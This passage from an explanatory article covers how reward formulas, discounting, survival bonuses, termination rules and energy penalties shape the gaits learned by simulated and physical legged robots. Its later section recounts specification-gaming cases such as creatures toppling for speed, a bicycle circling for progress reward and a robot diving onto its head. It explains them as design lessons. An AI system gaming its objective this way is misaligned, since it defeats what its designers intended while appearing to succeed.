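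lunge = 3.2 × (1 − γ⁵⁰)/(1 − γ)

walk = 1.2/(1 − γ)

| Discount factor | Return of the lunge | Return of the walk | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 126 | 120 | Lunge |
| 0.995 | 142 | 240 | Walk |
| None, 20-second episode | 160 | 2,400 | Walk |

Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.995 reverses the ranking, even though the speeds, the body and the reward formula stay the same. A discount factor of γ makes the algorithm count rewards over roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) time steps. At 100 steps per second, that is one second for 0.99 and two seconds for 0.995. The lunge lasts half a second, so with the one-second horizon the robot loses too little reward by falling to discourage the lunge.

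The discount partly determines what the robot learns, whatever the designer intends it for. Schulman and colleagues aim to maximise the total undiscounted reward, and they use γ only to make the gradient less noisy, acknowledging that it biases the result. In this example, walking earns 15 times the total reward of the lunge, but an algorithm using γ = 0.99 would still favour the lunge.

Their biped learned best with γ between 0.99 and 0.995, which covers both rows of the table, and its gait was fast. A robot that can run at 3 metres per second without falling earns more discounted reward than one that lunges, whatever the value of γ, so the example does not predict what their biped would do.

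### What the survival bonus specifies

Keeping γ at 0.99 but raising the bonus from 0.2 to anything above about 0.31 would also make the walk score higher than the alternative. The bonus adds the same amount to the reward at every time step, so it favors the policy that lasts longer.

Schulman and colleagues had a more basic reason for including the constant bonus. Without it, they write, the squared cost terms might produce a policy that ends the episode as quickly as possible. Suppose an untrained robot drifts forward at 0.05 metres per second while its flailing costs 0.15 per step. Without the bonus, it earns −0.1 per step, so falling after 20 steps gives −2, while staying up for 100 gives −10. The algorithm would then teach the robot to fall sooner. With a bonus of 0.2, each step earns +0.1, and the returns become 2 for falling and 10 for staying up.

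A bonus that is too large causes the opposite problem. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) examined a popular simulated humanoid whose reward includes a bonus of 5 per time step. If the humanoid stands still for 1,000 steps, it earns 5,000 minus a small penalty for effort. An earlier comparison had set the threshold for success at 2,500, which the humanoid could reach by standing still for just over 500 steps. The paper's method found policies that stood still for the whole episode, because early attempts to walk end in falls and lose most of the bonus. To address this, Mania, Guy and Recht subtracted the bonus during training.

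Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a two-legged walker that moves in a vertical plane. They trained each version ten times and left the bonus out when scoring the results. A bonus of 1 clearly worked best. With 0 the walker tended to fall forward, much like the lunge, and with 5 it balanced but never took a step.

Other evidence suggests the bonus is less essential. Mania and colleagues trained walking policies without it, and so did Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*. The other reward terms probably explain the difference. A bonus matters most when penalties can make the reward for an ordinary time step negative, and the walker in the tests of Reda and colleagues also lost reward for collisions and for pushing its joints to their limits. Designers still include a bonus, as in *HuMBLE*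 (2026), a method for training humanoids that uses a constant survival reward to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive.

### What the termination rule specifies

When the biped's centre of mass drops below 0.8 metres, its reward for the rest of the episode becomes zero. A fall reduces the robot's return only because of this rule. If rewards continued after a fall, the lunging robot could lie on the floor and collect 0.2 per time step, which at γ = 0.99 would raise its return from 126 to about 138. It might also learn to crawl. The threshold rules out crawling and very deep crouches, but treats every posture above it the same.

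Sun and colleagues removed the survival bonus and trained a simulated hopper, walker and humanoid, either ending the episode when the robot fell or letting it continue. All three learned to move with both algorithms tested when falls ended the episode, but none did when it continued. Ending the episode at a fall also changes the data the algorithm learns from. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to copy recorded movements, notes that without this termination the early data consist mostly of a character "struggling on the ground in vain".

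Training has to make a fallen robot earn less reward than an upright one, but ending the episode at a fall is not the only way to do this. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) removed the termination rules from several tasks and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the torso's height and a target height. They also started some episodes with the walker lying on the ground, and it learned to get up and then walk. In *DeepMimic*, ending the episode at a fall made little difference to walking, which scored 0.980 out of 1 with the rule and 0.974 without it. The reward already compared the character's joints with those of a person walking upright, so lying down scored badly even without the rule.

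The time limit can also change the result. If the algorithm treats an episode that stops after 20 seconds like one that stops because the robot fell, V will underestimate the future reward of even a perfectly steady robot. Reda and colleagues found that treating the time limit as an interruption instead of an ending improved learning significantly, especially for bodies that seldom fall.

In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), results for a simulated humanoid were sensitive to both the reward and the termination condition. A full account of what a designer specified therefore includes the reward formula, the discount, the length of a time step, the rule for ending an episode, and the starting states.

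### Only what progress requires

The biped learned to balance because it could not keep moving forward otherwise, so any command that prevented a fall had a positive advantage. It learned to lift its feet and place them far enough ahead for the same reason.

Rewarding progress does not select for qualities that make no difference to progress. If two gaits have the same speed, penalties and risk of falling, their returns are equal and the policy gradient does not favour either, even if one looks like a person walking and the other looks strange. Mania and colleagues trained the simulated humanoid 100 times with different random numbers, and in some of the slower runs it hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion.

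A desirable quality can still appear even when the reward does not encourage it. The biped trained by Schulman and colleagues had a smooth gait, perhaps because jerky movement wastes torque or makes falls more likely, or partly by luck. But if a quality is missing and progress does not depend on it, further training can't be relied on to produce it. The designer has to add it to the reward or change the conditions so that progress depends on it, for example by varying the terrain or penalizing energy use.

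A robot that always starts upright and never meets a disturbance during training can earn the full reward without learning to recover from one. Reda and colleagues measured this effect with their two-legged walker. A policy trained from nearly identical starting postures scored 2,459 from those postures, but only 644 when the joints' starting angles varied over 30 per cent of their range. A policy trained with the varied starts scored 2,358 on the same test.

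### What push tests measured

Schulman and colleagues judged their gait stable without pushing the biped. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that policies trained on the standard progress rewards learned a steady walking cycle, but small disturbances badly disrupted it, and the walker could not get up after a fall. They then gave half-second pushes to walkers trained under different conditions and measured how far each one travelled. Those trained from varied starting states did best, although none had been pushed during training.

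*DeepMimic* reports a better result. Its walking policy, also trained without pushes, withstood 0.2-second pushes of 240 newtons from behind or 300 newtons from the side. The sideways push changes the speed of a 45-kilogram character by about 1.3 metres per second. The paper suggests that much of this robustness comes from the random variation in the policy's commands during training, which acts like constant small disturbances. This is plausible, since a policy that walks with noisy motors gets some practice at correcting errors, but the paper does not test it.

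*Understanding the Stability of Deep Control Policies for Biped Locomotion* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports far less robustness than *DeepMimic*. Park and colleagues pushed a 72-kilogram simulated character sideways with forces averaging 200 newtons. Over 0.2 seconds, such a push changes the character's speed by less than 0.6 metres per second. A policy trained without pushes recovered in only 3.0 per cent of trials when walking normally and 10.1 per cent when walking in a moderate crouch. Differences between the tests may explain some of the gap. Park and colleagues pushed at the shoulder, which also tips the trunk, and varied the timing, while *DeepMimic* pushed at the pelvis halfway through the cycle. Their policy also had to handle many speeds and stride lengths, while the *DeepMimic* policy copied a single walk. Evidently, randomly varying the commands does not reliably produce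 a robot that withstands a shove.

Both sets of policies followed recorded or edited human motion, so neither shows directly how a robot trained only for speed would respond to a push, but they do show what happens when training includes pushes. Park and colleagues trained further policies with random sideways pushes and compared them with 29 people pushed in an earlier study. The simulated characters strayed from their line about as far as the people did. Like people, they also learned to take a shorter step after a push, even though their reward favoured the stride in the reference motion. The shorter step reduced their reward a little, but a character that had fallen could hardly match the reference at all.

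## How terrain and energy cost select a gait

Park and colleagues changed how their simulated characters stepped by pushing them during training, without changing the reward. Rough ground has a similar effect. A shuffle that works on a flat floor fails at a hurdle, so a designer who adds hurdles doesn't need a reward term for lifting the feet. A penalty on effort narrows the choice of gait further, because gaits with the same speed can use very different amounts of energy.

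### Rewards for an obstacle course

The best-known test of varied terrain is *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, by Heess and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained three simulated bodies: a two-legged "planar walker" that cannot move sideways, a four-legged body, and a humanoid with 21 motorised joints. A program generated a new course for every episode. It could contain hurdles, gaps, walls to walk around, platforms to jump onto or crouch beneath, or a mixture of ramps and hills. The policy received the state of its body and the height of the ground ahead, up to 8 metres away for the walker.

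The paper describes the reward as a simple one based on forward progress. For the walker it was:

r = 10v + 0.5n − |h − 1.2| − 10[h < 0.3] − 0.1|u|²

As in Schulman and colleagues' formula, v is speed and |u|² is squared torque. The new quantity n runs from 1 when the torso is upright to −1 when it is upside down, and h is the torso's height above the feet, in metres. The square bracket equals 1 when h is below 0.3 and 0 otherwise.

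The formula therefore describes a posture, upright with the torso 1.2 metres above the feet, but gives it little weight. Lowering the torso by half a metre reduces the reward by 0.5 per time step, as much as slowing down by 0.05 metres per second. A walker that meets a low platform at 1 metre per second therefore earns far more reward by crouching than by stopping. The formula heavily penalises only a near-collapse. When the torso is less than 0.3 metres above the feet, the penalty of 10 cancels the reward for moving at 1 metre per second.

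The humanoid had a different formula:

r = min(v, 4) − 0.005(v² + s²) − 0.05y² − 0.02|u|² + 0.02

Here, s is the sideways speed and y is the distance from the centre of the track. The humanoid gained nothing by exceeding the speed cap, usually 4 metres per second. The final 0.02 is a small survival bonus. Being 2 metres off centre lowers the reward by 0.2, so a humanoid that walks around a wall at 1 metre per second still earns much more reward than one that stops in front of it. No term covers posture, but the episode ended if the head came within 0.9 metres of the feet or, in other runs, within 1.1 metres of the ground.

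Neither formula is a pure progress reward. Heess and colleagues say that they adapted the formulas from earlier work instead of tuning them, and that they kept each body's formula the same on every terrain. The posture terms may well have helped the walker find a decent gait to begin with, but because they were the same on every course, they can't explain why it jumped on one and crouched on another.

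### Jumping and crouching without a term for either

After training, the walker could jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself, leap over gaps and crouch under platforms. These skills appeared reliably across training runs with different random seeds. The four-legged body learned to climb or jump over some obstacles and to turn left or right around those it could not climb.

The reward for speed is enough to produce hopping over hurdles. A walker that stops at a hurdle earns nothing for speed for the rest of the episode, while one that happens to hop over it can keep earning reward on the next stretch of track.

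The robot first has to clear a hurdle by luck, which is very unlikely if all the hurdles are tall. Heess and colleagues therefore tried a curriculum, a training schedule that gets harder as the robot improves. One walker trained on courses that mixed low and high hurdles at random, and another on courses whose hurdles grew taller along the track, so it reached the tall ones only after clearing the low ones. The walker trained on the graded courses improved faster on test courses with low hurdles and with tall ones. The published comparison shows one representative policy for each kind of course, so it is better evidence that grading the hurdles helps than of how much it helps.

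The researchers also tested whether training on hurdles improves more than jumping. They trained walkers and four-legged bodies on either flat ground or hurdles, then changed the friction, scattered rubble, tilted the ground or altered the strength of the motors, with no information about the change provided to the policy. Policies trained on hurdles tended to perform better, notably so in some tests. Hurdle training probably includes a lot of practice at recovering from awkward positions, because a robot rarely lands from a jump in perfect stride.

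### Why hurdles remove a shuffle but not a waving arm

When the terrain varies, the algorithm optimizes the average return over all the courses. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a shuffling gait has a return of 100 on flat ground and 10 on hurdles, while a gait with high steps has 95 and 80. On flat ground alone, the shuffle's return is higher by 5. If half the episodes have hurdles, the shuffle averages 55 and the high steps average 87.5, a lead of 32.5 for the high steps. Varied terrain removes the shuffle because its poor performance on hurdles now lowers its average return in every batch of training.

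A harmless oddity, such as a waving arm, persists on rough ground as on a flat floor, because gaps, slopes and rubble change the gait's return by the same amount with or without the oddity. A narrow doorway might remove it, because the arm would hit the frame.

The humanoid's results fit this account. In the video released with the paper, it runs with its arms flailing. The only term in its reward that concerns the arms is the small torque penalty. Some of the flailing may help with balance, since a runner's arms can counter the rotation of the legs, but the paper does not test this.

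Its gaits also varied far more between training runs than those of the other two bodies, even with identical settings. Heess and colleagues found that some of the unusual gaits took longer to learn or ended with lower returns. They suspect these are local optima, meaning gaits that any small change makes worse even though a very different gait would score higher. They regard other unusual gaits, which performed as well as the rest, as alternative solutions.

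### A higher price on effort

The torque penalty does distinguish a waving arm from a still one, but designers usually make it small. Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, attribute this to a fear of disrupting the main task, and say that such a small penalty hardly reduces excessive torque. They raised the penalty and changed the training so that simulated characters could still learn to walk. Their reward was:

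r = b − 3|v̄ − v*| − 3|y| − (tilt) − w|a|

In the reward, b is the bonus for staying up, v̄ is the average speed over the last two seconds, v* is the target speed, and y is the sideways drift. The tilt term penalises a torso or head that is not upright and facing forward, and |a| is the overall size of the joint torques. The four-legged character had a slightly larger weight on speed. For a simplified biped walking at 1 metre per second, b was 4 and w was 0.4.

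With the torque penalty's weight w reduced to 0.1, the biped walked without falling but moved jerkily, with an average torque of 5.96. The full method produced a calmer gait, with an average torque of 2.01. The penalty per time step is only 0.4 higher for the jerky gait than for the calm one at the lower weight, but 1.6 higher at the higher weight, so the higher weight favors the calm gait much more strongly.

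But when Yu and colleagues used the larger penalty with ordinary training, the characters typically learned to stand still or to fall slowly. A biped that stands still loses 3 for missing the target speed but keeps its bonus of 4, so it receives about 1 per time step before the torque penalty. Early in training, a biped that tries to walk is penalized for its clumsy torques and soon falls, losing the bonus.

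To get past this stage, Yu and colleagues gave each character temporary support, as if an invisible spring and damper were attached to its pelvis. One force kept it from drifting sideways and another pushed it towards the target speed. In the version they preferred, the support weakened every three seconds within an episode, and the whole range of support shrank once the character could stay balanced for six seconds and earn at least 70 per cent of the return it had earned with full support. They added the second condition because a character could pass the balance test by standing still. The final policy walked without support.

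The choice of support affected what the character learned. In a narrow passage between two walls, it learned to lean on a wall. As the walls moved apart, it leaned further until it fell.

A low-torque gait can still be lopsided, with one leg doing most of the work. Yu and colleagues discouraged this by adding another quantity for the algorithm to minimise:

L = Σ |π(s) − M(π(M(s)))|²

Here π(s) is the policy's average command in state s, and M swaps left and right. If the policy lifts the left leg in some posture, it should lift the right leg in the mirror image of that posture. Because the formula compares commands instead of postures, the gait can still be uneven when the robot's situation is uneven. For example, a humanoid carrying 10 kilograms in its right hand moved its left side more vigorously to compensate.

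For the running biped, an index of the torque difference between the legs, where 0 means they match, fell from 0.498 to 0.003. For walking, the index fell from 0.113 to 0.015, and average torque fell from 2.98 to 2.01 even though the symmetry formula does not measure effort. This is probably because the policy no longer had to learn each leg's movements separately, which made a good gait easier to find.

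The biped walked when its target speed was 1 metre per second and ran, with both feet leaving the ground, when the target was 5. Only the bonus in the reward and, slightly, the torque weight had changed. The full humanoid mostly relaxed its arms when it walked and swung them when it ran, which steadied its torso. One would expect this from a penalty on torque, which should eliminate arm movements that don't help. When the researchers made the humanoid's legs much stronger, however, it hopped, so the motor limits had also been helping to select the gait.

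### A real robot that changed gait with speed

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested a similar idea on the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot of about 12 kilograms. Their reward was:

r = 20v* − 20|v − v*| − s² − ω² − 0.04P

The first term is a survival bonus that grows with the target speed v*. Sideways speed is s, turning speed is ω, and P is the total mechanical power of the 12 motors, which is the sum of each joint's torque times its speed.

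Power differs from the torque that Yu and colleagues penalised. A robot holding a deep crouch needs torque at its knees, but its joints aren't moving, so P is zero even though real motors would draw current and heat up. The formula also subtracts power whenever a joint absorbs energy, as if the robot could recover all of it. "Energy" in these rewards is therefore also a proxy, and later designers often count the absolute value of each joint's power instead.

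In simulation, Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three speeds on slightly uneven ground, then ran the policies on the physical robot. The reward did not specify the order in which the feet should move. At the lowest speed, the robot walked, putting its feet down one at a time. At the middle speed, it trotted, moving diagonally opposite legs together. At the highest speed, it bounced, landing on all four feet almost at once and spending about half of each cycle in the air.

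In simulation, they compared the policies with a model predictive controller that had a hand-set footfall pattern for each gait. The table gives the energy used per metre, apparently in joules.

| Target speed | Gait | Learned policy | Predictive controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The learned walk used 65 per cent less energy than the controller's, but the learned bounce used only 3 per cent less. The controller was not designed to minimise energy, so the comparison doesn't show that learning beats one designed well for that purpose. Fu and colleagues also ran the controller's three gaits over a range of speeds. Walking used the least energy at low speeds, trotting at around 0.9 metres per second, and bouncing at high speeds. The learned policies had settled on whichever of the three used the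 least energy at each target speed.

Without the energy term, the robot learned to tap its feet rapidly on the ground, which could burn out a real robot's motors. When training kept the energy term but used flat ground, all ten runs produced tilted, unstable gaits. The uneven ground made the robot lift its feet higher, and the energy term discouraged needless movement, so the result depended on both.

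The gait also depended on how the robot was trained, because a reward can favour a gait that training never finds. When Fu and colleagues trained one policy for all speeds from the start, it learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted at high speeds even though this wasted energy. To avoid this, they had to train it first to imitate the three separate policies.

### When standing still earns more

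The same reward shows how heavy an energy penalty can be before walking stops being worthwhile. For a robot moving forward at or below the target speed, the first two terms add up to 20v. Its power P equals the energy it uses per metre, E, multiplied by its speed. Leaving out the sideways and turning terms, and writing w for the energy weight, the reward becomes:

r = v(20 − wE)

A robot standing still gets a reward of 0, so moving scores higher only if wE is less than 20. With w = 0.04, moving scores higher as long as the robot uses less than 500 joules per metre, about 16 times what the finished walk uses.

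Early in training, a robot that thrashes its legs and barely advances can easily exceed that limit. About 500 rounds into the 15,000-round training run, the robot learned to stand still using little energy, and only later did it begin to move. By then it presumably wasted less energy, so small random steps could bring E below the limit and produce a positive reward.

A larger weight makes this escape harder and can eventually remove it. At w = 0.3, the limit is 67 joules per metre. The fully learned walk and trot would still earn more reward than standing still, but a learner would have to find an efficient gait almost immediately, and the bounce would earn less than standing still even when perfectly learned. At w = 1, the limit is 20 joules per metre. All three gaits use more energy than that, so standing still earns more reward than any of them, and more training would not help.

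A weight below that point can still spoil the gait, because the robot may save energy by moving more slowly than commanded. *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) reports that too large a weight makes speed tracking less accurate, and proposes an energy term that changes with the robot's speed.

Another remedy is to start with a small effort penalty and raise it. Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking*, trained simulated human bodies with up to 90 muscles. A strong effort penalty early in training made learning collapse, even at values that would have produced efficient walking later. Their algorithm therefore raises the penalty only while the body is walking well enough, and eases it when performance drops. This works much like the supporting forces of Yu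 and colleagues, because in both cases the learner can already move forward before it faces the full effort penalty without help.

### Other explanations for the change of gait

In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) removed the energy term from another four-legged robot's training and left the rest unchanged. They measured the cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by the product of the robot's weight and the distance it travelled. The robot trotted with a cost of transport of 0.28 when the energy term was included, and bounded at 1.18 when it was removed. Adding explicit requirements for how many feet should touch the ground and for how long raised the cost of transport from 0.28 to 0.43. They trained each version 12 times, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

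Other tests show that the energy term relies on both the limits placed on the robot and its map of the ground. Removing the limits on joint torque, speed and similar quantities let the policy exploit the simulator, and its cost of transport rose to 1.53 even though the reward still penalised energy. Without the map, the robot barely walked. A robot that cannot detect a step in advance has to lift its feet high everywhere, which the energy penalty discourages. Even with the map, the energy term made the robot somewhat worse at crossing difficult ground.

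Energy may also be the wrong explanation for some changes of gait. *DeepTransition* (2023) argues that avoiding falls matters more. In its simulations of a four-legged robot, changing from a walk to a trot on flat ground both saved energy and reduced the risk of falling. To cross a series of gaps, the robot changed from a trot to a pronk, a jump with all four legs together. Of the criteria the paper compared, only the risk of falling improved with both changes. The two explanations are compatible if energy determines the choice when several gaits are safe, as on easy ground, and the risk of falling determines it otherwise, though bipeds have fewer safe gaits to choose from.

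### Energy terms on two legs

In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the range of workable weights for an energy penalty can be narrow on a biped. They trained policies for BRUCE, a humanoid 70 centimetres tall, with nine different weights. Small weights saved little energy, large ones caused frequent falls, and none gave a satisfactory trade-off between saving energy and staying upright.

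They then set a limit on energy instead, equivalent to an average of 2.5 watts at a walking speed of 0.1 metres per second. During training, the algorithm strengthens the penalty when the robot exceeds the limit and weakens it when it does not. The designer still has to find a suitable limit, but can state it in watts. On the physical robot, this policy used 1.75 watts, compared with 3.91 for a policy with an ordinary energy penalty and 9.12 for a predictive controller, at nearly the same speed.

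The robot also bent its knees less, stepped more lightly and shook its body less, though the reward had no term for straight knees. It did have terms for the timing of foot contacts, the time each foot spent in the air and the height of the swinging foot. When Huang and colleagues removed the requirement for left-right symmetry, the robot walked unnaturally. In this experiment, saving energy improved a walk whose steps the designers had already described. It did not determine whether the robot walked or used some other gait, and running would have had no benefit at 0.1 to 0.2 metres per second.

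On two legs, minimising effort can also lead to a gait that rests on the joints instead of using the muscles. The simulated humans of Schumacher and colleagues pushed their knees past straight and let the joint's mechanical limit support them. Benbrahim and Franklin's robot had locked its knee in much the same way to keep its body high. Schumacher and colleagues added a penalty, which they call pain, for forcing joints past their limits and for heavy impacts. With this penalty, the simpler bodies walked much like people, although the researchers had used human measurements to choose the penalty weights. The same approach produced running when they rewarded speed itself instead of a walking pace.

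In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) returned to the idea behind Toddler, a body that walks downhill with little or no power. Early in training, they tilted gravity by 5 degrees for a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints, so that walking forward on a flat floor was like walking down a slope. They also penalised energy that the joints added, but not energy the joints absorbed, and rewarded any forward speed within a broad band. They then removed these three aids and finished training under normal gravity.

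In simulated forward walking, the method reduced the cost of transport by 6.8 per cent at 0.5 metres per second and by 15.2 per cent at 2 metres per second. When Choi and colleagues left out the reward for forward speed within the band, the energy penalty led the robot either to move forward on one leg or to walk using more energy. Leaving gravity tilted throughout training roughly doubled the cost of transport at 2 metres per second, because the policy never had to adapt to level ground.

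The savings were smaller on the physical robot. Forward walking used 4.5 per cent less energy, which is within the variation between trials, and the robot still walked with bent knees. Choi and colleagues then added a reward for resembling recordings of people walking. The robot stood more upright and swung its arms, and its forward cost of transport fell from 0.555 to 0.436.

The recordings contain no information about the G1's motors, yet training with them saved more energy than the energy terms had. The robot was therefore capable of an efficient upright gait that the earlier training had not found. One reason may be the reward's other terms, which include some for posture. Another may be the search itself, since training a robot with 29 joints can settle on a bent-kneed walk that every small change makes worse. Fu and colleagues had a mild version of this problem when their single policy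 kept trotting at high speed. Training can get stuck in many more ways on a humanoid, so an energy penalty selects an efficient gait less reliably than it did on four legs.

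## How robots earned progress rewards without walking

The humanoid that Choi and colleagues trained did walk, but it wasted energy by keeping its knees bent. Other learners have earned a progress reward by falling over, riding in circles or sliding along the floor. These cases have different causes, although people often group them as examples of a computer taking its instructions too literally. A better reward formula would not have prevented all of them.

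### Speed gained by falling

Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, ran into the problem in 1994 with simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. He used an evolutionary algorithm, which tests a population of candidates, keeps the highest scorers and fills the next generation with altered copies of them. The algorithm could change the creatures' bodies as well as their movements.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of such incidents that Sims co-authored, reports that the score was a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or a snake-like crawl. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid, and fell over.

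Height raised the score because a taller body moves farther when it falls. As a rough estimate, the midpoint of a stiff pole of height H moves H/2 to the side when the pole topples about its foot. Averaged over ten seconds, that is 0.1 metres per second for a 2-metre pole and 1 metre per second, a walking pace, for a 20-metre pole. A robot can't grow taller, so it gains only a little from a fall, and a lunge beats a steady walk only when heavy discounting makes later rewards count for almost nothing.

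Sims still selected for speed but changed the start of the test so that creatures could not gain speed just by falling from their starting height. Before measuring anything, the program switched off friction and the creature's muscles and let the body sink until its centre of mass stopped falling. When Sims later had pairs of creatures compete for a cube, he made taller ones start farther away so that they could not win by toppling onto it.

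Changing the score to close one loophole can open another. Lehman and colleagues also describe Peter Krčah's attempts to breed creatures that jump. Krčah first scored the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some creatures evolved into towers that stood still. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures evolved into long poles with heavy tops, which toppled head first and swung their feet into the air without jumping.

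A physical robot found a similar loophole in 2022. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, trained the four-legged Unitree A1 without any simulated practice, for about 20 minutes on each of five surfaces, including a mattress, a lawn and a layer of bark. Their reward was:

r = r_v − 0.1ω²

Here ω is the turning speed. The term r_v equals 1 when the robot's forward speed lies between a target and twice that target, and it falls steadily to 0 on either side. A robot standing still receives 0.5.

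In early experiments, the robot dived onto its head. Smith and colleagues had measured forward speed along the robot's own body, from tail to nose. If the nose points down at an angle θ, while the robot moves horizontally at speed v_h and drops at speed v_d, the measured speed is:

v_body = v_h cos θ + v_d sin θ

When the trunk is tilted at θ = 30 degrees, a robot that drops at 1 metre per second without advancing has a measured forward speed of 0.5 metres per second. When the robot walks with a level trunk, θ is close to zero and the two ways of measuring agree almost exactly. A designer who checked the formula on a robot that already walked would probably have missed the mistake.

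The original formula could give a falling robot a higher reading than one standing safely. Smith and colleagues fixed this by projecting the forward velocity onto the ground plane, and the robot then learned to walk on all five surfaces. The speed estimator they used outdoors consistently gave readings that were too low, but that error did much less harm, presumably because a faster gait still produced a higher reading than a slower one.

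The reward was also only part of the specification. Smith and colleagues restricted each joint to a range around a default pose, and in simulation the robot made no progress without this restriction. They think the restriction and their choice of sensor readings allowed such a short formula to produce a natural-looking gait.

### A bicycle that circled

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to balance and then to reach a goal. Their first experiments rewarded the bicycle for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, they explain in a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) university lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

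Suppose a bicycle gets a reward of 1 for every metre it moves closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. A lap that takes it 10 metres closer and then 10 metres back earns 10. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, riding straight there earns 1,000 and ends the episode. A hundred laps also earn 1,000, but the bicycle can keep circling, so without discounting or a time limit its total reward has no upper limit.

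Circling earns progress reward slowly, though. Far from the goal, a bicycle riding in a circle of radius R gets 2R closer to the goal during half of each 2πR lap. It therefore earns 1/π, or about 0.32, per metre ridden, compared with 1 per metre on the straight road to the goal. A skilled rider with a short horizon would therefore head for the goal. The bicycle may have circled partly because it was still learning. A beginner that can hold a steady turn, but cannot yet steer towards a distant point, already earns reward on every lap.

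Krakovna and colleagues describe the same flaw in a boat-racing game. The designers rewarded the boat for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to go in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race.

If the bicycle loses 1 point for each metre it moves away from the goal, the penalties cancel the rewards for approaching, and a full lap earns nothing. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a theorem that generalizes this fix.

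### Shaping that cancels

The designer first chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for every state s. For the bicycle it could be minus the distance to the goal, which rises as the bicycle gets closer. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The γ is the same discount factor that the algorithm uses for the return. Over three time steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to:

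[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, as do the other intermediate terms. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as the task continues indefinitely. The total then approaches −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started.

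The shaping therefore changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen adds that policies that are nearly the best also remain so.

If the designer leaves the factor γ out of F and just subtracts metres lost from metres gained, the bicycle can still earn reward by riding a lap. Later rewards are still discounted by γ, so if γ is 0.99 and the bicycle gains 10 metres now and loses them 100 time steps later, the discounted loss is only 3.7 and the lap earns a net reward of 6.3.

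Klassen works through an undiscounted example with four positions in a row, followed by a goal worth 100. Each move loses 1. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the learner can keep gaining 1 by going back and forth. If the designer instead uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions, a step forward still earns 2 but a step back loses 4. The round trip then loses 2, the same as without shaping.

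When an episode ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) is left over, and it can differ between policies. To keep the guarantee, the designer has to count the final potential as zero. The simplest progress reward, the change in position, is already F with Φ equal to position and γ equal to 1. If the designer counted its final potential as zero, the last time step would cancel everything the robot had earned by walking. The progress reward would then only guide the robot towards some other objective, such as reaching a door, and without one the robot would have no reason to walk.

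By the theorem, potential-based shaping therefore preserves the original objective, whether or not it is a good one. If Smith and colleagues had added such shaping to speed measured along the robot's body, any policy that was best under the faulty measurement would have stayed best. A designer also cannot use this kind of shaping to make a robot prefer an efficient gait to a wasteful one of equal speed. Energy penalties are useful because they change which policy is best.

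The theorem also does not guarantee faster learning. Klassen notes that learning would be easy if Φ(s) equalled the highest return obtainable from state s, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a humanoid and found that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally. However, the potential-based reward terms were much less sensitive to their weights, which is useful when engineers have to set a dozen of them by hand.

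### A slide along the floor

Krakovna and colleagues' example of the walker with hooked legs comes from *AI Learns to Walk*, a 2019 video by the programmer Code Bullet. The walker is a simulated, roughly human figure built from blocks. It starts upright, then folds its legs into a W beneath its body and slides across the screen on its side.

Krakovna and colleagues list this as a case of exploiting a simulator bug, and trace it to incorrect assumptions about the simulated physics. They do not give the reward formula or say how anyone fixed the problem. If the formula rewarded distance, it measured distance correctly, since the figure crossed the screen. The error was probably in the simulated contact forces, which let the figure keep sliding where friction would have stopped a real robot.

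The designer could prevent this slide by ending the episode whenever the trunk touches the floor, but an upright robot might still exploit the faulty contact by sliding on its feet. Correcting the contact physics removes all the tricks that depend on the fault. Varying the simulated friction, as designers of physical robots already do, also helps against a trick that works only at one friction value, but not if every simulated floor has the same error.

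Krakovna and colleagues argue that policies exploiting simulator bugs matter outside simulation too, because the designer's mistake was a false assumption, and designers also make false assumptions about the real world. A walking policy that relies on a bug usually scores well in simulation and fails on the physical robot, where the bug doesn't exist. The designer finds out only after training, possibly after an expensive fall.

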